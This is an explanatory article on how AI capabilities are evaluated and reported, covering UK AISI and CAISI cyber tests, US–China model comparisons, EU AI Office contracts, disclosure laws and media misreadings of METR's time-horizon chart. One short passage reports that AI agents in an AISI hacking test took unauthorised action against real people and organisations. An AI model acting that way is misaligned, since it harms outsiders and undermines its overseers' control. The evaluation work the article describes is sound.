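AISI ran most tasks ten times per model and drew error bars of one standard error around the averages. The standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of tasks and s is how much the success rate varies between them. For example, with invented figures of 36 tasks and an s of 0.42, the standard error is seven percentage points. A score of 50% would then have a bar from 43% to 57%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%. Readers who mistook the bars for 95% intervals would think the results were about twice as precise as they are. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. METR's intervals allow for groups of related tasks, and if AISI's tasks are grouped in a similar way, its error bars are too narrow.

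AISI warns that small differences mean little, that its results are not a forecast, and that it may still be underestimating models. The executive summary gives the eight-month doubling time but omits that AISI considers it an upper bound, so the true pace may be faster. It also reports that models beat biology experts by "up to 60%". That figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best model scored roughly 61%, which is impressive but still leaves many wrong answers.

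The doubling time soon proved too long. AISI had revised it to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026), and two models then did much better than even the new trend predicted. Over a year, the length of tasks grows 2.8-fold at the old rate and 5.9-fold at the revised one. AISI had promised regular editions of the report, but UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no second edition by 25 November 2026. The newer results are scattered across blog posts, so an official who knows only the report could easily miss them.

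One of the two models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics suspected exaggeration. AISI was well placed to check because it had been running the same hacking tests since 2023, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

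UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* supported much of the claim. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could conclude only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in. AISI advised organisations to install updates, restrict access and keep logs, and referred them to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

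### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI has published several comparisons of Chinese and American models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model whose files anyone can download, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
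| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Research-style science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Combined rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The combined rating is calculated with a version of item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

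CAISI then used the rating to estimate that DeepSeek V4 was "about 8 months" behind, since it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months.

Both estimates are easy to understand from the table. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on research-style science, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and the puzzles. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles, with one benchmark each, made up two fifths of the total, while the three mathematics contests shared one fifth. Someone who cared more about science and mathematics could have given them more weight and found a shorter lag. CAISI also had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

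To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. DeepSeek's poor results on the two non-public tests may have a cause other than bias by CAISI. AISI suggests in its trends report that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, though outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check.

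Officials have been less careful with such findings. In October 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covered earlier models but not DeepSeek's newest. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) quotes him saying that DeepSeek "lags far behind" and that its weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But weak performance doesn't make a model dangerous, and the evaluation's evidence of danger came from separate tests of security and censorship.

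A year later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cited NIST's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable at hacking of any downloadable model so far. The chairmen argued that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity. They treated Chinese strength as a reason not to depend on Chinese AI, although Lutnick had drawn the same conclusion from Chinese weakness. Both arguments may be reasonable, but the conclusion evidently didn't depend much on the measured gap between American and Chinese models.

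### Kimi K3, from release to Congress in four weeks

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It did so well in Arena's user rankings that Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Until then, according to Axios, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release. It covered only hacking, which Arena's rankings do little to measure. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best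 American models. The institutes summarised its performance as "significantly below" the frontier.

That is accurate, but AISI's April results make it less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same simulation, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on that test. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview.

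The comparison also measures raw ability, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, though customers use versions with them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks, and Moonshot was about to release the model for download. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable model that refuses.

In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted the finding on safeguards and asked how the Commerce Department would prevent incidents involving future Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The finding had reached a congressional overseer within three weeks of publication, quickly by official standards. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so Khanna was asking Lutnick how he would respond to his own department's results.

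### Is CAISI a disinterested third party?

CAISI is a third party because it doesn't build or sell AI models, but it belongs to a department that promotes American industry, which makes it harder to be disinterested. When the centre got its 2025 name, Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The administration also has reason to prefer that Chinese models such as DeepSeek perform poorly. In November 2026, Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were considering a "name and shame" approach to discourage American companies from using Chinese models.

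There is little sign that this has distorted the scores. Most of the benchmarks are public, so anyone, including DeepSeek, can rerun them. CAISI's results are also fairly consistent with those of UK AISI. In July, UK AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the hacking ability of an American model from February and the overall ability of one from December. Britain is a close American ally and may share some of its preferences, but British ministers have less at stake in American companies' sales.

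Political pressure is more likely to affect what the centre tests and publishes. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials then told CAISI to pause public reports while they carried out the order. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

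Even so, this doesn't look like a simple campaign to make China look bad. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on Chinese models' censorship and propaganda, the findings most likely to embarrass Beijing. The objections have come from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that public findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

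The centre's leadership has been unstable too. One director lasted four days in April and the next resigned in July after about three months. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff were now informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the attention could bring the centre more money. Although the centre tests OpenAI's models, the company has also asked policymakers to support the centre. A credible public evaluator may be more useful to OpenAI than a weak one.

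AISI depends on developers' goodwill too, and has partnerships with several of them. But in 2026 it disclosed an embarrassing incident that a politically cautious institute might have kept quiet about. During one of AISI's own hacking tests, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why the model had done it.

### Brussels hires specialists

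The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, so its evaluations can have legal consequences. After the revelations about Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit.

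The AI Office has hired outsiders to extend that capacity. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts. Five cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth is for software for evaluating AI agents.

For each danger, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to harm and what level of ability should cause concern. They then build tests. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, specifies that the new tools will be private to the Commission. This should keep the questions out of training data, but taxpayers are then funding tests that other evaluators can't use.

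METR advises on loss of control, and Technopolis Group, a consultancy, works on sociotechnical risks. The research nonprofit FAR.AI leads the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons risks. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the work will include threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026) will build the biological tests and has already won a contract from CAISI.

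The tender's budget is small. If its six parts were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. In six months of 2026, METR alone secured funding commitments worth roughly seven times the whole tender.

Another difficulty is the small number of specialists. SecureBio works for European and American government bodies and also evaluates Anthropic's models. If European and American officials agree about a model's biological risks, part of the reason may be that the same people wrote both sets of tests. SecureBio also has a conflict of interest, however honest its staff are, because it helps to police Anthropic while needing the company's permission to publish.

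### What the law requires

The AI Office differs most from AISI and CAISI in its legal powers. If it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is following the AI Act, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

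Most leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the act. Its rules on outside evaluation go much further than those in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act:

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The act's duties began in August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
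| Must the developer use outside evaluators? | Yes, if it has signed, with two exceptions | No, but it must disclose how far it used them | No; close to California's approach |
| What the government receives | A report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
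| What the public receives | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California |

A developer that has signed the code can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It can also skip it if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a lot in a field where METR can't fill its vacancies. The rule also depends on who counts as qualified and independent, and the European Commission has been consulting experts on this.

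Under California's SB 53, a company that uses no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing this. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Disclosure still has some value, because customers and journalists can compare companies, and the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

None of the three requires anyone to publish an evaluator's full report. The EU does the most to get outside evaluators' findings to a regulator, but a legislator or a hospital might see only the developer's summary of them.

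### Licences and the federal bills

US federal law has no equivalent. Trump's June order lets the NSA decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered", but submitting them for review before release is voluntary, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. AI executives also signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September, which included independent external audits. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor those commitments. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

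Several bills in Congress would make outside testing or auditing compulsory. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill there. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

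The argument for licensing evaluators is that developers otherwise have an incentive to hire lenient ones. A regulator could refuse a licence to a firm with a stake in its client, and withdraw one from a firm that overlooked obvious problems. Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron show the danger of lenient auditing, but Andersen's accountants were licensed, so licensing alone does not guarantee rigour.

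Getting a licence also takes time and money, which a large consultancy can spare more easily than a nonprofit with 35 employees. In a field with so few specialists, strict entry rules could leave developers waiting for an evaluator or give them grounds to ask for an exemption. Whoever grants the licences can also exclude evaluators whose findings are inconvenient. That risk would be greater if CAISSI granted them while its staff report informally to the White House. An independent licensing board whose members serve fixed terms would be safer, but Congress would have to create and fund it.

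## What happens to the findings in the press and online?

Most people who know METR's time-horizon chart probably first saw it on social media or in a news story. METR published it on 19 March 2025 with a forecast that, in under five years, AI agents would "independently complete" a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). Social media posts soon extended the claim to tasks in general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the paper made no such claim. None of the posts they saw considered that progress in software might not carry over to everything else.

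The chart kept spreading. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote in a 2025 letter that it was "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Nathan Witkin from January 2026, quotes that line and describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots on X. The venture capital firm Sequoia used the trend the same month. By April, The Star had reported that Wall Street investors studied the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or tapering off. Some people had said the chart was holding up the global stock market, and the reporter thought this might be only a slight exaggeration.

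METR's main public corrections came only after people had been sharing screenshots for more than ten months, although the original paper had also discussed its limitations. On 22 January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. Two weeks later, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, an explainer by Grace Huckins (2026) in MIT Technology Review, reported that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours could be anywhere from two to 20. The next day METR opened a page about the measure, which now addresses common misunderstandings.

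Even reporters who know about the misunderstandings can repeat them. The Star's profile cites the "most misunderstood" headline and explains that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. But it says that the length of task an agent can complete "reliably" has been doubling, and it never mentions that the success rate is 50%.

### The 12-hour estimate

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February 2026. It first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours.

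Five days later Sky News covered the result in a report that Coast FM republished as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). Sky explained that a model fails as often as it succeeds at its time horizon, and described the interval as extremely large but did not give its bounds. Joel Becker of METR told Sky that staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing. Sky also reported that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months, although the measure that doubles is the length of software tasks.

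On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, which its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. METR's software had been penalising steep curves when it fitted a curve to each model's results. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a curve from following random quirks in the data too closely. Here the penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For a model as strong as Opus 4.6, the 50% point lies near the far end of the data, and a flatter curve reaches it at a longer task length. Without the penalty, the model's estimate dropped by about 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes, and the interval became 5 to 66 hours. Estimates for other recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

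The correction spread slowly. On 17 March, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) still used METR's February figure of "more than 14 hours" in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*. In April, Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) gave the old estimate with the old interval, so its readers learned that the figure was uncertain but not that it had been corrected. Becker also used 14 and a half hours in an interview that Lee quoted on 2 April. Lee's article gave the corrected estimate and interval, which he found by hovering over the model's dot on METR's page, something readers can't do with a screenshot.

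The difference between 14.5 and 12 hours is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Ajeya Cotra, who had to revise her forecast because of the result, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she didn't take the specific number literally.

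News reports usually rank a new model against the last one, and the chart is poorly suited to that. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had an estimate of about six hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. METR says that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models' results are correlated. Even so, it sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the intervals can hide even obvious differences. The intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly better.

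On 20 March METR published several alternative calculations for Opus 4.6:

| Calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human completion times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length, which is why the nine-hour result gives the model a lower time horizon despite a better record. The drop on private tasks comes mostly from a handful of public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them.

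All these results are within the published interval but below the headline figure. At least one reasonable change has the opposite effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who tried a task and failed, and found that this raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### The reaction to Mythos Preview

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, with its notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes alarmed posts flooding Twitter soon afterwards. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph, so that nobody could measure the model's limits any more.

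Marcus called this a red herring, because a model that succeeds half the time on METR's longest tasks still has plenty of room to improve before it succeeds 80% or 95% of the time, and because the tasks cover only software. He also cited a chart by Ramez Naam showing Mythos Preview close to the existing trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index.

Wildeford and Marcus were both partly right. METR made clear in its notice that it had run out of tasks hard enough to estimate a 50% horizon precisely. Some people took this limit of the test suite as evidence that the model itself had no limit. Marcus's 80% horizon only partly avoids the problem, because METR calculates it from the same simple curve as the 50% horizon, so a shortage of hard tasks can distort both.

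Marcus also objected to extrapolating from the graph, which he compared to assuming that a baby who doubles its weight in four months will keep doing so until it leaves for college. One Twitter user had joked that time horizons would reach 580 times the age of the universe. Starting from 16 hours, that would take about 52 doublings, or roughly 17 years if they doubled every four months. The trend will have to break long before then, but that is little evidence about whether it will break in the next year or two. In November METR found that the time horizon was still doubling, about every 3.6 months.

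### What a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean

The 12 hours are how long a human expert would take, and the most common mistake is probably to read them as how long the model can work alone. The Star's profile introduces the chart in roughly those terms, as a way to find out how long agents can work before getting stuck. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. Doing many short tasks doesn't give a model a longer horizon either, because a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

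Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon applies mostly to software work, which makes up most of METR's tasks. It doesn't mean the model can do every task that takes a person 12 hours. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.6, its horizon for such work would be about seven to 18 minutes. In its January note, METR put the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

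Some reports drop the success rate or contradict it. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* gives the 50% figure but says in the same sentence that the model can "reliably" do tasks of nearly 15 hours. At 80% success, Opus 4.6's horizon was just over an hour. METR's fitted curve implies that the model would succeed only about two-thirds of the time even on a four-hour task. According to METR, some work isn't worth automating unless the success rate is at least 98%, because failures are costly or hard to detect.

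A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can replace an employee for 12 hours. The people METR timed were new to each project, whereas an employee knows the code, the customers and what the manager wants. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and don't come with a clear pass mark. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, either. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

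Finally, the chart doesn't include every leading model. After adding Mythos Preview in May, METR still hadn't published estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, although CAISI had rated GPT-5.5 well above Opus 4.6. METR has limited staff and prioritizes models it needs to assess for risk. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure. The chart may therefore go a few months without a new record only because METR hasn't had time to evaluate the newest models.

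### Why the caveats get lost

The chart is easy to understand because it uses hours. Everyone knows what a day's work is, but hardly anyone knows what a score of 150 on Epoch's index means. Hours are also easy to misunderstand, because readers interpret them from their experience of people. A person who can do one difficult 12-hour job can usually do it again next week, can usually manage other jobs of that length, and spends about 12 hours on it, but none of this is necessarily true of an AI model.

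The steepness of the line also causes confusion. Charts with ordinary and logarithmic scales are both accurate, but they leave very different impressions. On an ordinary scale, the line is nearly flat for the early models and rises sharply for the latest ones. One commenter on Marcus's post wrongly claimed that an ordinary scale would show only steady, incremental gains. In Lee's figures, the time horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, and later from three hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On an ordinary scale, the later rise is 15 times as large as the earlier one. On a logarithmic scale, it is smaller, because the later gain was fourfold and the earlier one was tenfold.

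Headlines usually have room for only one number, but an editor can still present it carefully. In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the word "some" rules out the worst misreading, that the model can handle every task of that length. The article also gives the much shorter horizon at 80% success and reports that METR considered the upper limit of more than 20 hours likely to be noise.

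Reporters seem more willing to include a limitation when it is a finding in its own right. METR's November 2026 update tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and the poor results appeared in headlines. The full headline of Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) adds that AI "still fails the judgment test". Newsroom America's headline also mentioned the weakness, but neither headline gave a success rate.

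Faisal's summary leaves out the improvement in models' judgement. It says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both reports also say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The first chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling every seven months, and four was roughly the rate in the January 2026 version. Someone who compares four months with the new figure of 3.6 will think that little has changed, although METR's estimate of the pace has almost doubled since the first paper. Faisal was relying partly on The Information, and Newsroom America on MIT Technology Review. Each retelling can leave out which version of the chart a figure came from.

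People also tend to see what they already believe in the chart, which The Star's profile calls a Rorschach test. Optimists have used it to argue that human-level AI is close, and people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching. Sceptics similarly used METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, to support their existing views.

Numbers that make AI look bad also lose their caveats. In August 2025, news outlets reported an MIT study as showing that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The podcast host Rob Wiblin calls this a myth. He says that Forbes, Axios, The Hill and dozens of others repeated the figure, and that it contributed to a fall in technology shares.

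METR's staff don't always make their caution easy to report. Becker told Sky that the measurements made him nervous, but also that the situation was serious and that he had stopped paying into a pension. After the Opus 4.6 result, another METR researcher wrote in a note to old college friends, which he also posted online, that he was now very confident the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". Someone can doubt a single estimate and still be alarmed by a trend that has lasted for years, but most readers will remember the remark about the pension better than the uncertainty in the estimates.

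### Measures that become memes

Thompson starts from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. He proposes a version for online debate, where a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". In his version the number can stay the same while people attach meanings to it that its makers never intended, whereas under Goodhart's law people change their behaviour to improve the number. He still thinks AI's technical progress has been incredible, and that the chart, read correctly, points to more disruption than sceptics expect and a smaller economic effect than enthusiasts predict.

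The main reply is that the chart's popularity introduced many people, perhaps including some officials, to a real trend. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a plain-language guide for people interested in AI policy, Philip Fox calls the chart a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. Popular accounts can also be careful. In *The most important graph in AI*, Benjamin Todd argues that the trend matters a great deal, but he also explains that AI hasn't yet automated much office work because most valuable work isn't made up of well-defined, hour-long tasks.

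Witkin doesn't accept this defence. He thinks the chart shows how easily flawed research can win over even experts if it lends a "sheen of rigor" to a story they already believe. Popularity isn't evidence that a measurement is sound, but the doubling time has some better support. ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's completion times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might change the doubling time.

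METR's January note likewise defends the long-run slope but claims no precision about particular models. Its author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The reply to Thompson therefore works well for the trend but badly for the latest data point. Unfortunately, the press usually reports the latest data point, because a new model breaking a record is more newsworthy than a slope that has barely changed.

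## What goes wrong when one number stands for AI progress?

METR's time horizon covers mostly software, is measured at 50% success, and has a wide confidence interval. Someone who knows this can still mistakenly treat it as a gauge of AI progress in general. The measurement itself is part of the problem, but its units are also hard to interpret, other measurements disagree with it, and companies change their behaviour once a number matters to them.

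### The tasks and the people METR timed

Witkin begins his criticism of the test with METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, seldom runs short of resources, can usually recover from a mistake, and works in a setting that changes only when the agent changes it. METR used such differences to give each task of a minute or longer a "messiness" score. On the messier half, no model in the first paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because those tasks are closest to what software engineers do.

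Kwa and colleagues gave a partial answer in the same paper, finding that models improved on messy tasks about as fast as on clean ones. If that continues, models will only be some months behind on messy work. For example, a horizon ten times shorter on messy work than on METR's tasks would be a gap of about 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. In its January note on limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, a lag of 19 to 24 months at the same pace.

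This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't help a minister who wants to know what AI can do now. It also depends on the messiest work improving at the same rate as the rest. Even METR's messier tasks had a scoring program, so they provide little evidence about work that nobody knows how to score.

Witkin also checked whether models could have seen the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR had taken from its main collection. Of these, eleven already had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. METR later found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about seven hours on private tasks alone, instead of 12. Even if memorisation caused the whole difference, the effect would equal less than three months of progress at the current pace.

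Witkin criticises the human sample most strongly. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and ended up with completion times from about three successful attempts per task. He considers it unscientific to generalise from so few people, drawn from one network, to software engineers as a whole. METR also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so those who worked slowly earned more.

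The pay scheme included bonuses for speed. For example, on a task that took people four hours on average, at $100 an hour, success earned a $200 bonus and the fastest person got another $400. Someone who deliberately took two extra hours would gain $200 in wages and give up perhaps a one-in-three chance of the $400, worth about $133. The bonuses therefore weakened the incentive to work slowly but didn't remove it, though anyone with other paid work to do had less reason to take extra time.

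Slow workers make every horizon too long, but they hardly affect the long-run trend. Suppose people took 10% too long on four-minute tasks and 50% too long on 12-hour tasks. The apparent growth from GPT-4's four minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 180-fold. The true growth would be 132-fold, which makes the doubling time only about 6% longer. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, the true trend would be steeper than it looks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

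METR had no usable human completion times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, so it used expert estimates instead. The 29% figure comes from a study of METR's data by Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Nguyen and Fithian focused on METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They refitted the results of 26 models using a spline, a flexible curve whose steepness can vary. To check that the spline wasn't just following noise, they fitted it to four fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. It beat a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy scores.

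Their curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a tenfold rise in that range is a much smaller step than the same rise at longer horizons. The correction most affects estimates for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. It hardly changes the estimates for the strongest models.

A time horizon is useful only if the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI will fail it. Human time is a good predictor across METR's whole suite, despite the flat stretch, but it may not be elsewhere. Fithian and Nguyen cite a 2026 study by Mertens and others, which found that human time only weakly predicted AI's success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A "time horizon for office work" might therefore mean very little, even if someone could afford to measure it.

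Other parts of the study are more favorable to METR. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability on the suite without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. METR's chart is evidently a good record of how well models do on METR's tasks, even where "minutes" is the wrong label. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend either. The method doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so it doesn't force the points into a line.

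They do warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the suite they studied stopped. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, one ordinary upgrade could raise the horizon from a week to a month, and officials would mistake it for a much larger advance.

### Does AI capability have a unit?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the problem is worse than one flat stretch. One degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but tests of ability rarely work like that. A pupil who gets six out of ten in maths is probably better than one who gets four, but nobody would call them 50% better. Lewis argues that every measure of AI has this weakness. These measures can usually rank models, but they can't show how far apart the models are.

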